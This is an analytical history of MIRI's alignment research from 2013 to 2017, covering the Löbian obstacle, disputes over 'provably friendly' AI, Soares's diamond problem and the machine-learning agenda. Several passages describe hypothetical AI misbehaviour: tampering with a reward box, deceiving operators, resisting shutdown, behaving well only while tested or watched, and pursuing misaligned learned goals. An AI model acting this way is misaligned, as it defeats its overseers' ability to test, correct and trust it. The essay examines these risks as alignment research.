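A participant in MIRI's workshops answered that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. The student was confident that the original AI would make only safe changes because it would demand a proof of safety first. That confidence depends on the principle that whatever the AI proves safe is safe, which the AI cannot apply to a successor like itself. No one could verify a distant descendant line by line, either. The first AI in a series has to trust the millionth, which the 999,999th will design using principles that neither the first AI nor its programmers understand. The only argument that could cover the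 millionth AI is a general one, that each AI builds only safe AIs because its maker did.

The student found this very abstract and asked for a concrete example. Human reasoning does not seem to run into Löb's theorem, the student said, so an AI might be able to reason in a similar way. The workshop participant agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but doubted that it could provide the confidence a Friendly AI would need when rewriting itself. The participant also conceded that no real AGI could serve as an example of the obstacle, because nobody could yet write one down.

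Another participant in the discussion gave the example of an AI-controlled robot arm that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button. Pressing the button kills a puppy, so a safety module vetoes any plan with a noticeable chance of pressing it. The designers then let the AI edit its own code, subject to the same veto. The question is whether the module would really refuse to let the AI replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

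The module probably would not need to judge its own soundness to approve the new routine, because it could verify that the routine sorts correctly, much as a person could. The example supports the student for changes like this. The obstacle appears when the AI proposes to replace the safety module with a smarter one, whose verdicts the old module cannot predict. The designers could forbid that change, but then the module would stay the same while the program it supervised became more capable. So the importance of the Löb problem depends on whether a self-improving AI will need to upgrade the part of itself that judges upgrades, and whether it will need something close to proof when it does. MIRI's researchers expected that it would, and the student did not.

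### Muehlhauser's warning about "provable" friendliness

Even people who followed the institute closely were unsure what it was trying to do. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* opens with Karnofsky saying that he and two colleagues often criticised MIRI's choices, "But I don't really know what you guys are doing or why".

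That same month Muehlhauser addressed the word "provably" in an article for MIRI, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He began with cryptography, where "provable security" had been a goal since 1979, when Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently read messages in his encryption system could also efficiently find the factors of a very large number. Cryptographers believe that factoring such numbers is hard, but nobody has proved it. Rabin's theorem therefore guarantees only that the system is as secure as factoring is difficult.

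The system also had a weakness the theorem did not cover. Soon after Rabin published, Ron Rivest pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Attackers have also recovered secrets from a computer's electricity use and radiation, and a proof rarely rules out attacks of these kinds.

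Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later another team showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

Muehlhauser concluded that people can never be completely certain that a specification includes everything they care about, or that a proof contains no mistake. He thought both problems would apply to an AGI, and that the first would be much worse there than in cryptography, because specifying friendliness takes a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Software that checks proofs line by line could probably have caught the error in the 2007 paper, but no proof checker can detect that its users have specified the wrong thing.

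He therefore denied that an AGI could ever be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. Formal methods were meant to complement testing and, all else being equal, to give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. But he then summed up MIRI's message about Friendly AI by saying that a system proved correct "might work", and that if "we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

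According to the slogan, proof is necessary for success but not sufficient. This is consistent with his warning about the two gaps, but it is a much stronger claim than that proof usefully complements testing. Nothing in the article supports the word "definitely", since the cryptographic examples show that proofs can fail to protect a system, not that every unproved system fails. A reader who remembered only the slogan could easily have concluded that MIRI planned to prove a whole AGI correct.

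Muehlhauser ruled out that reading in a footnote to the same sentence. MIRI did not expect to be able to formally verify an entire AGI, and did not necessarily think it had to. An early AGI might have several layers of control, with only the top one designed so that its makers could prove things about it. In a robot built this way, the top layer might choose among plans while lower layers interpreted camera images and moved the limbs. A theorem could establish that the top layer never selects a plan when its information indicates that the plan will hurt someone, but not that the lower layers will recognise a person in a camera image.

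In another footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. He had looked for an example of Yudkowsky using that phrase and found none. Muehlhauser thought that if Yudkowsky had ever used it, he had probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, not about its behavior in the physical world.

### The argument of August 2014

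In August 2014, after the article appeared, a critic on LessWrong still wrote that MIRI intended to make a provably friendly AI. This would require a formal definition of friendliness that means exactly what it should, followed by a proof, and the critic thought it very unlikely that anyone would complete either step without error. Yet all of MIRI's known research seemed to the critic to concern formal proof systems, with nothing about testing, confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world, or safeguards for when something goes wrong.

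A participant speaking for MIRI replied that, as far as they could tell, "we've never claimed that". The participant guessed that people had seen "proof" and "Friendliness" in the same sentence and, understandably, had not read the papers. They explained that MIRI used logic because it is expressive enough to build toy models, which can give researchers a general idea of the new problems of controlling an AGI. Testing a system and analyzing its likely failures require more knowledge of it than anyone had about AGI. The participant called this explanation a simplification.

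Someone in the thread then accused MIRI of changing its reasons for studying logic. According to this critic, MIRI's original reason was that people cannot confine or test a self-improving AI and so have to get it "provably right on the first try". After that reason came under attack, the critic said, MIRI said it had been building toy models all along. The critic admitted that the new reason was better, but thought it sensible to doubt the judgement of people who change their reasons and find that their original course of action is still the best one. Another participant suggested that MIRI was switching between a bold claim and an easily defended one.

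MIRI's representative asked where anyone from the institute had said that it needed to get an AI provably right on the first try. The representative also asked what that could mean, since nobody can write a specification that includes the whole universe. One participant had collected several of Yudkowsky's old remarks. In one, he planned to finish the decision theory of self-modifying systems, implement it and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win". In another, he suggested that saving humanity would come down to, metaphorically, nine people and a brain in a box in a basement.

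These remarks are strong evidence that Yudkowsky had once hoped a small group would build the AI. They contain nothing about proving it safe.

The representative then said that MIRI wanted "a sufficient guarantee of stably friendly behavior" before anyone passed a point of no return. That would plausibly require good solutions to several problems, including stable self-modification, a decision theory that an agent would not want to replace after thinking about it, and indirect normativity, which means having an AI work out what it ought to value instead of giving it a finished list. MIRI did not expect these solutions to add up to a definite proof of safety. Engineers who use formal methods on today's safety-critical software don't get one either, but proving particular internal properties gives them more assurance.

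A critic asked whether "otherwise" meant compared with nothing or compared with informal methods. The critic also thought the formal approach had a particular drawback for AI, because people who fix an AI's goals in advance so that they can prove things about them may lose the ability to tell it to stop doing something unpleasant. Another commenter preferred an AI whose goals change as it learns, so that a program trained to recognise smiles might eventually understand that smiles matter because they show people are happy.

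This is a serious objection to proving that an AI will always keep one particular goal. It is less serious for formal work in general, since people can also try to state and prove that an AI will accept correction, a problem Soares and Fallenstein included in the agenda later that year. The comparison with informal methods went unanswered, and nobody in the thread had a way to measure how much safer a system is with a proof of some internal property than with careful engineering alone.

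MIRI's earlier writing suggests that the charge that it had invented a new reason was wrong. Yudkowsky had used the Gödel Machine as a toy model in 2004, and he explained the purpose of the tiling paper in similar terms more than a year before the 2014 argument. But early on he had also hoped that real AIs would prove their own rewrites correct. The two reasons are compatible. MIRI's representative emphasised toy models and mentioned the hope for actual proofs only when pressed, so readers could reasonably think that MIRI's explanation had changed.

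The denial "We've never claimed that" was too sweeping. In October 2014, Muehlhauser added to his footnote in the MIRI article after a reader sent him several passages that could have contributed to the confusion, including Yudkowsky's 2008 phrase "provably correct Friendly AI".

### How the proof claim stood at the end of 2014

The strong form of the proof claim, that MIRI aimed to prove that a whole AGI would behave safely in the world, is wrong about the research of 2013 and 2014. The papers assume the specification and environment model that such a proof would most need. Muehlhauser had published his doubts about verifying an entire AGI ten months before the August argument, so he was not backing down in response to that thread. The best evidence for the claim is Yudkowsky's message of January 2005, though even there he did not expect to prove every step. The 2013 slogan is weaker evidence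 because its author qualified it in the same article.

The weak form, that MIRI aimed to prove particular properties of an AGI's internal parts, is much closer to the truth. Fallenstein and Soares thought self-improving AGIs would likely use some kind of formal logic whenever they needed very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. Yudkowsky was more cautious in his post, suggesting only that something like mathematical reasoning might suit certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of an AI's development.

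MIRI's researchers kept to this position in the next two years. In a survey of the work on trusting successors, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares wrote that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In 2016 a reviewer summarised MIRI as believing that robust reasoning would be "meaningfully analogous" to logical reasoning, so that whatever blocks a proof would also block a practical reasoner. MIRI replied, in comments that Open Philanthropy published, that the systems it had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do.

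The weak form still overstates the case if it refers to the papers' immediate purpose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved things about imaginary agents to find out what goes wrong when a reasoner tries to trust another like itself. They and their colleagues hoped that proofs about parts of a real AGI would be possible later, but they had no AGI, or even a design for one, to prove anything about.

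## 2014 to 2015: The research agenda and the idea of a hand-written AGI

When MIRI published its agenda in 2014, nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so most of the work of aligning a real one could not begin. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that people could make progress on in the meantime, that few others were studying, and that ordinary AI research might never solve. A solution had to help people build aligned systems in particular, and the problem had to be one that people could not safely leave to an early AI. A capable automated engineer could do good work on computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, but if an AI has an incentive to deceive its programmers, they can't trust it to work out how to remove that incentive.

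These criteria excluded the formal verification of software. Soares and Fallenstein considered its techniques "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but left them out mainly because an active community was already studying them. The omission is weak evidence against the strong form of the proof claim. An institute that planned to certify a whole AGI would have had good reason to work on the tools for doing so, but it could also have borrowed them.

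It was harder to show that the chosen topics would help with alignment in particular. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research to some people, and that progress on them might make any intelligent system easier to design. They answered that people might well build a smarter-than-human system using methods they barely understood, but would be unlikely to align it. So Soares and Fallenstein were not predicting that the first AGI would come from theory like theirs.

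### Stating the problem before solving it

The "formal understanding" that Soares and Fallenstein wanted starts with an exact statement of the problem, and an explanation of why a particular system solves it can come later. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction shows what an exact statement can look like.

In Solomonoff's setting, an agent receives one bit of data at a time from an unknown environment and predicts the next bit. To state this problem exactly, a theorist must decide which environments are possible, how probable each is, and how to score the agent. Solomonoff allowed any environment that a computer program could generate, treated simpler ones as more probable, and scored the agent on its predictions. Marcus Hutter later let the agent act as well as observe. AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser that Yudkowsky criticised in 2005, is Hutter's solution to that larger problem.

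No real computer could run either theory in full, but MIRI's researchers valued them as definitions. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) described them as the closest thing to a definition of what it means to learn optimally in the real world. The three researchers also thought the theories had a fundamental flaw, because the environment in each theory cannot contain another system as powerful as the learner, whereas the real world can.

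The agenda's work on self-improvement involves a similar idealisation. Soares and Fallenstein proposed to use formal logic to study how an agent can trust its successors, the subject of the papers on Löb's theorem, even though almost all of a smarter-than-human agent's reasoning would involve logical uncertainty. They pointed out that engineers already use formal logic where they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, and they hoped the work would show what a theory of uncertain reasoning would need to do.

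They expected readers to object that the difficulties might be artefacts of logic, since practical agents "must eventually use logical uncertainty rather than formal logic" to think about smarter successors. They replied that many of the same obstacles appear in early probabilistic logics. That was a reasonable ground for continuing, but it provides little evidence about systems that reason quite differently.

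### The diamond problem

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015. The next month, in *MIRI's Approach*, he explained that the institute chose its problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The designers of a real AGI will have limited computing power and will want it to respect complicated human values, so he imagined a case with neither difficulty. Someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond (carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms) as possible. The computer may take apart anything to get the carbon. Soares thought nobody knew how to write a program that would do this.

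He compared this with a task that enormous computing power would solve. An indestructible box shows the computer pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer treats every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that conflict with what it has observed and uses the rest to predict how well each plan would score. In the standard version of this method, a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ(*p*), so a program three bits shorter than another counts eight times as much. The computer chooses the plan with the largest value of

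Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*) × (the score that *p* predicts for the plan),

where the sum covers all the programs that still fit the evidence.

The computer runs each program *p* and reads off a score, without needing any information about how *p* works. Because it goes only by the score, the box that gives the score has to be indestructible. If the computer could open the box, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to alter it so that it always gave the maximum.

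This method doesn't work for diamonds, because nothing in the world supplies a diamond score. The computer has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and estimate how many have the right bonds, but the programs it uses as guesses may have no part that anyone can recognise as carbon. Rewarding the computer whenever it seemed to be making diamond would bring back the problem with Yudkowsky's green button, since the computer would pursue the reward instead of the diamond.

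The computer may also revise its model of physics. In a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares described an AI that first models the universe as made of atoms and has a goal that refers to carbon atoms. Later it develops a model in which atoms have nuclei. Soares wanted it to work out that what it used to call carbon corresponds in the new model to atoms with six protons, and perhaps to ask its operators how they feel about isotopes. He didn't want it to decide that none of these atoms is "true carbon" and search the whole universe for some.

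In Soares's diamond problem, the imagined program has to learn physics for itself. The problem is hard because the programmers can't give the program a finished description of the world with the carbon already labelled. It is still easy to picture MIRI's staff trying to write the code, because Soares presented the problem as a programming exercise and even specified that the computer runs Python.

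### Shannon's chess program

Soares wanted a solution for a computer that could never exist, and he didn't want anyone to run that solution. He explained why by comparing the problem to perfect chess, as Yudkowsky had in 2013 and the agenda had in 2014. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. Poe observed that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine followed necessarily from the step before, while no move in chess necessarily follows from another.

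In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess. It would consider every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on until every possible game had ended. Then it would work backwards. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the player whose turn it is, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Then

value of a position = the largest value of −(value of the next position) that any legal move can produce.

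The minus sign is there because the next turn belongs to the opponent.

The calculation is far too long for any real computer. *MIRI's Approach* counts forty-six years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion without computing the full game tree. Practical chess programs rely on approximations and rules of thumb. Shannon's formula gives their designers an exact account of what they are approximating, and without one it would be hard to justify confidence in a rule of thumb. Soares wrote that the point of understanding a problem formally "is not to run the resulting algorithms", but to develop concepts such as the game tree. Nobody should want to run the diamond program anyway, because the exercise deliberately ignores everything the computer would destroy.

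He also gave an example closer to AGI. DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start working on AGI. Legg and Hutter's work describes AIXI, which could solve any problem of learning from rewards if it had unlimited computing power. The founders evidently thought it useful to know that a solution existed in principle, even though DeepMind was not trying to build AIXI.

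These examples show that an impractical solution can guide practical work, but they are less convincing as evidence that theory has to come first. Chess has short, exact rules, so Shannon knew from the start what counted as winning, while MIRI was still looking for the equivalent of the rules. Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, but he chose only successes and didn't estimate how often attempts to lay foundations in advance had failed. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in the agenda that application has often preceded theory, but argued that safety-critical work should be an exception because mistakes can be fatal. That is a reason to want the theory first, but it doesn't make the theory easier to find.

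### Objections to the essay

Soares also posted *MIRI's Approach* on LessWrong, where Jacob Cannell objected that MIRI had inherited an old view of computer science in which researchers look for exact solutions. Cannell thought modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and engineers judge a technique by trying it. He suggested that imagining unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because it tempts theorists to extrapolate the whole world far into the future and then define values over the exponentially complicated result. Children manage with much less, he argued, because they start with a small model of the world and extend it and their values together.

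Soares replied that he wasn't looking for exact solutions, and that even AIXI only guesses what its environment is like. He said he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling, and would be astonished by one that avoided it. Another commenter, Squark, pointed out that Cannell had conflated two distinctions, since computer scientists have plenty of theory about approximate algorithms.

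Cannell then made a stronger argument, that the most useful approximations are often too complicated to analyse formally, so people have to test them. Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from databases of logical sentences using many improvised rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, such as Bayes nets, which replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. Soares believed that AI still lacked other tools of that importance.

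Cannell disputed the history, arguing that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were finally replacing expert systems almost everywhere else. With neural networks, people write fairly simple code and training generates the complexity.

Later events have supported Cannell's confidence in neural networks. Another participant wrote in 2015 that nobody sincerely expected superintelligence to be built from them any time soon, a remark that a reader in 2025 called "deeply ironic". But the success of neural networks doesn't resolve Soares's concern that people fail to understand what they have built. David Krueger made this point in the same thread, writing that researchers understood the methods for finding a solution relatively well, but not the solutions those methods found, and that the solutions are what matter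 for safety.

Kaj Sotala raised a more specific difficulty. A computer with unlimited power can keep one complete model of the world and derive everything from it. A real system would have to switch between rough and detailed models, using the detailed ones only when the extra precision was worth the extra computation. Because it would have no single true model, it would never discover that such a model has no carbon in it. Its designers would instead have to make sure that "carbon" kept referring to the right things in every model. Sotala thought that anyone building an AGI would need to solve this problem, and that experiments with machine learning were the best way to solve it.

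If Sotala was right, this part of the diamond problem fails one of MIRI's criteria, since ordinary AI research would solve it. Soares did not answer him in the thread. The objection shows how an assumption meant to simplify a problem can change which problem people study, though it doesn't show that idealised solutions are useless.

The commenters also argued about testing. Cannell suggested starting with about a hundred childlike AGIs and repeatedly selecting the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. A commenter called Manfred replied that an AI which depends on people has a reason to please them whatever its goals are, so good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence. It will also gain options it never had during the tests. An AI that wants stamps may buy them while it is weak, consider stealing or printing them once it is as smart as a person, and try to turn the Earth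 into stamps when it is smarter still.

Cannell proposed testing AIs in simulated worlds where they wouldn't know they had creators. Manfred thought a smart AI would later learn what the simulation had left out and might then behave very differently, and nobody could settle the question in 2015. Soares's usual example of a search producing something its testers didn't expect was the circuit that became a radio. When a reader of *MIRI's Approach* asked whether he had other examples, Soares said this was just the first that came to mind and named two more papers from the 1990s.

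### What "hand-written" could mean

People who say that MIRI wanted a hand-written AGI could mean that programmers would type in its knowledge and rules, or that it would learn for itself using learning and planning methods its designers had chosen and understood. They could also be describing researchers who work out concepts on paper and build nothing. MIRI's statements from 2014 and 2015 support these descriptions to very different degrees.

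MIRI's researchers explicitly rejected the idea of writing human values into an AI by hand. Soares and Fallenstein thought that writing out everything an operator intends in a form a machine can read was "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They thought an AI would have to learn people's values instead, and they worried about how this could go wrong. If an AI were trained on many scenes of happy humans, labelled good, and suffering humans, labelled bad, it might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and fill the world with simple animatronic figures. They therefore wanted the AI to notice what its examples left ambiguous and ask its operators.

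In the June 2015 session, Soares said of human values that "we really don't want to be coding in the answer by hand". His diamond program has to discover physics, and in his reply to Cannell he gave expert systems, with their databases of sentences, as an example of what better theory replaced. So the strong form of the hand-coding claim, that people would write out an AGI's abilities and values as code, is wrong about this period.

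The idea of an AGI built on algorithms its designers understand fits the evidence much better. In *MIRI’s Approach*, Soares expected that any highly reliable AI would need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency". He hoped MIRI's work would let programmers develop solutions they deeply understood. In his exchange with Cannell, he imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its picture of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain how to set up the system, what data to give it, and how it then discovers general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected to hear that the AGI was just a big neural network trained for a long time.

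Soares had made a similar choice in June, when a questioner suggested that MIRI's ideas might help others build dangerous AI. He conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring AGI sooner. But he said he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches.

These remarks support the weak form of the hand-coding claim, that MIRI aimed at an AGI whose main reasoning follows algorithms people designed and understand. But "at least some components" could be much less than the main reasoning. Soares also maintained that the theory would be useful whatever architecture the first AGIs had, and thought it quite plausible that early superintelligent systems wouldn't be human-designed software at all. Still, when he explained how the theory would help, he nearly always described programmers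 using it to design something. He said little about how it would help anyone who had already trained a system they didn't understand.

In 2015 MIRI was working out concepts and not building anything, so "hand-writing an AGI" is a misleading name for its work. When someone asked how likely MIRI was to create the first AGI with superhuman programming ability, Soares said the chances were not great and that MIRI "is not attempting to build an AGI". He said MIRI might consider designing AI systems itself if it developed a theory of advanced agents under many simplifying assumptions, then one with far fewer, and then found out how to make practical systems highly reliable, all before anyone else came close to AGI. He thought this unlikely. He also thought it was too early to write components for a real AGI, because nobody knew what its architecture would look like.

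### Why the papers looked like blueprints

A definition of an ideal agent can look the same as a plan for building one, because both specify what the agent observes, what it prefers and how it chooses. Readers of a paper on AIXI can't tell from the equations whether the author means to build an approximation of it or to use it as a standard for judging other systems. MIRI's choice of names made the two harder to tell apart. It called its main research area highly reliable agent *designs*, and *Vingean Reflection*, a report by Fallenstein and Soares, is subtitled "Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents", which sounds like a feature of a product under development.

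The researchers also wrote about building AGI. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to focus on what people would need to know to build a minimal reliable system with general intelligence. They suggested that an ideal decision theory could reveal a procedure "for real agents to approximate". In his essay, Soares hoped to find places where "core AGI algorithms are missing". Readers who took these passages for the early stages of an engineering project misjudged how far away the engineering was, but the passages did connect the research to building AGI.

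Soares's jokes can't have helped. In the June session, someone asked him what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years, and he answered "FAI", short for Friendly AI, before pointing out that the wording was "hope" and not "expect". He also put the number of Friendly AIs produced at the top of his list of ways to measure MIRI's success, with a winking face. His serious five-year hope was a "fully naturalized AIXI", meaning a solid theoretical understanding of how to make a Friendly AI that is part of the world it reasons about, given absurd amounts of computing power. Anyone who didn't know that MIRI used AIXI as a definition could easily have thought he was naming a machine.

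Soares called the papers' models very limited toys that capture only a small part of the problem. Many assume abundant computing power, plenty of time between actions, a known list of possible actions and preferences supplied in advance. A real project would have to do without most of these. He regarded formal logic as one tool alongside probability theory, statistics and linear algebra. He expected programming to become much more important once MIRI understood its problems better and knew how to solve simplified versions of them.

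## 2016 to 2017: Whether the program meant to replace machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI began a second line of research, on how to align an AGI developed through machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, about half of the team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. MIRI (2016) described its general research as "agnostic" about whether smarter-than-human systems would resemble present-day machine learning. But deep learning had progressed so much that the three researchers wanted to study what would follow if similar techniques led to AGI.

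An institute that wanted to get rid of machine learning would hardly have put half its researchers on this question. Yet over the next year MIRI's staff also wrote about moving AI development toward designs that people understand better. "Replacing machine learning" could mean any of these aims:

- Abandonment: building AI in some other way, with little or no learning from data.
- Steering: getting developers to build the most capable systems so that people understand how the main reasoning works, while still using learning.
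- Supplying theory: giving developers, including those who train neural networks, concepts that help them understand and check what they make.

Abandonment is the strong form of the replacement claim, and steering is close to the weak form. Supplying theory need not replace anything.

### The machine learning agenda

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagined asking an advanced learning system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. They would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one that covered the planet in robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. They proposed eight problems, which the May announcement had illustrated with examples:

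- Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training examples don't settle a new case, and to ask.
- Robust human imitation: training a system to do a complex task as a person would. One existing method rewards it for fooling a second program, so it has no reason to copy anything that program can't detect.
- Informed oversight: getting a system to report what a person needs to know to judge its work, such as whether it plagiarised a story.
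- Generalizable environmental goals: making a system want a strawberry to be in the room, rather than want its sensors to register one.
- Conservative concepts: training a system on a hundred burritos so that it makes ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that technically qualify and cost less.
- Impact measures: getting a system to build a house for a homeless family without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.
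- Mild optimization: getting a system to stop when it has achieved its goal well enough.
- Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist shutdown.

Taylor and her co-authors explained the ambiguity problem with a parable about an army that trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training pictures show all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud, so the network learns to tell them apart by brightness. A better learner would keep every rule that fits the pictures, including "bright means Soviet" and some rule about the shape of the tank. It would then look for a picture on which the rules disagree, such as an American tank in the sun, and have a person label it, which would eliminate the brightness rule.

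Existing methods of this kind had statistical guarantees, but most assumed either very simple rules or new examples drawn from a source the learner already had access to. If the Soviets began disguising their tanks after the army deployed the system, the guarantees would no longer hold. Taylor and colleagues wanted much stronger guarantees, such as that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

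The new agenda covered mostly different problems from HRAD, rather than adapting HRAD to neural networks. A chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda in July, compares it with the 2014 agenda. Of the HRAD topics, only realistic world-models has a rough counterpart among the new agenda's eight problems; decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have none. Several of the eight instead develop questions that Soares and Fallenstein had raised in 2014 under value specification and error tolerance. To make the difference clearer, MIRI changed the earlier agenda's title from "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" to one that includes "Agent Foundations".

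MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas. It expected the new one to help more if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and descended directly from current techniques. In a public Q&A that October, Taylor said the researchers had imagined having the technology for AGI in about twenty years, and that it would be similar to deep learning. Soares said in the same session that the new agenda reflected the views of recently hired researchers and was not a shift in the institute's strategy. MIRI still thought that alignment would be much harder without a basic theory of reliable reasoning.

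The agenda did not last long as a major project. Taylor and LaVictoire had left by the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported that the institute still considered the problems highly important but had reduced its work on them because they had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) reported that its reviewer had thought the move toward machine learning a mistake and was surprised by how little it had changed what MIRI published.

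MIRI was still interested in machine learning. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its researchers had come to think AGI before 2035 somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier, so they gave more weight to the possibility that AGI would share features with current learning systems. MIRI was also hiring software engineers to test safety ideas related to machine learning.

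### Taylor's argument for HRAD

Before leaving, Taylor wrote the clearest account of why her colleagues thought HRAD was necessary. She drew on a conversation with Soares, and MIRI told its newsletter readers that she had written up the "key motivations" for the research. Because the institute's researchers did not all agree, she sometimes put "MIRI" in quotation marks to mean the views shared by Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. She was confused about some details of their position.

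Her account depends on a distinction between top-level reasoning, which follows algorithms the designers understand, and subsystem reasoning, which arises inside the system and which they don't understand. One of her examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had recently beaten one of the world's best players. At the top level, AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of a game and spends more effort on the promising ones. It also improves by playing against itself and adjusting the numbers in its neural networks. Its designers chose these procedures and can explain them.

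One of the networks learned in training to suggest moves for a given position. It may in some sense be predicting what will happen after each move, but whatever it does is subsystem reasoning.

Taylor thought that AlphaGo's top level explained most of its success, but that in other systems the subsystems could determine the behaviour instead. She imagined a program that breeds strategies for video games, keeping and combining those that score well. With enough computing power, it would find strategies that plan ahead. The system's behaviour would then depend on what those strategies were planning for, which the breeding procedure doesn't specify.

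By "good consequentialist reasoning" she meant the human ability, so far missing from AI, to work out the consequences of actions across many areas of life and choose accordingly. A "pivotal act" is one with a large and lasting effect on the world's prospects, such as preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI. Her argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will use good consequentialist reasoning.
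2. If AI development continues on its default path, it won't produce such reasoning at the top level.
3. Therefore the first systems capable of a pivotal act will, by default, have it only in their subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
5. Therefore the default path leads to powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

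Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so a critic has to dispute 1, 2 or 4. In support of step 2, Taylor pointed out that nobody had a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and that theory usually lags behind practice. As a reason to doubt the step, she noted that AlphaGo's search already handles part of the problem of logical uncertainty without a complete theory. The value of a Go position follows logically from the rules, but AlphaGo can only estimate it. Future algorithms might handle more of the problem in equally understandable ways.

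In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) gave a biological example that supports step 4. Natural selection favoured human brains only for their success at passing on genes, yet people came to value love, justice and good food for their own sake, and many use birth control. Soares expected that a neural network trained to pursue an objective would similarly acquire a goal of its own, which would match the objective closely in training but could diverge sharply in new situations.

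This prediction is somewhat weaker than Taylor's "random goal". It also rests on a single case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can examine their products and plan better tests for them. But developers who don't understand a subsystem may not know what to test for, which is what worried Soares.

### Four ways to avoid the catastrophe

Taylor listed four possible paths to aligned AI, each of which responds to a different part of the argument:

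- Limited AI: People do the consequentialist reasoning and use AI systems as tools, so step 1 is false. Such a team might be far less effective than an AI that reasons for itself.
- Trust in the default path: Ordinary AI research keeps the top level in control, so step 2 is false. Researchers could then concentrate on giving the top level good objectives.
- A core of good reasoning: Theorists discover simple principles behind good reasoning, and developers build AI on them. The default path described in step 2 then gives way to a different one.
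- Aligning a "messy" AI: Researchers accept that the important reasoning will happen in a subsystem and find a way to give it the right goal, despite step 4. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, was pursuing this path.

She described the third path as an effort to find the core and "ensure that AI is developed through this paradigm", and called it the main purpose of MIRI's HRAD research. This is strong evidence that MIRI hoped to steer the development of AI, because she was a MIRI researcher who had discussed the matter with the institute's director, and MIRI recommended her account to its readers. The word "ensure" also suggests a more ambitious aim than publishing a useful theory and letting developers decide whether to use it.

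Taylor noted that the third path would not have solved the whole problem, because people would still have to direct the top-level reasoning toward a good objective. She also conceded that nobody had clearly argued that studying decision theory and MIRI's other topics was the way to find the core. Someone could instead study how to train systems that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. A reader of her post doubted that there was a core to find. The reader was quite confident that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, and expected them to be a pile of hacks with no simple description. If the reader is right, the third path fails, but Taylor's argument for expecting a catastrophe still holds.

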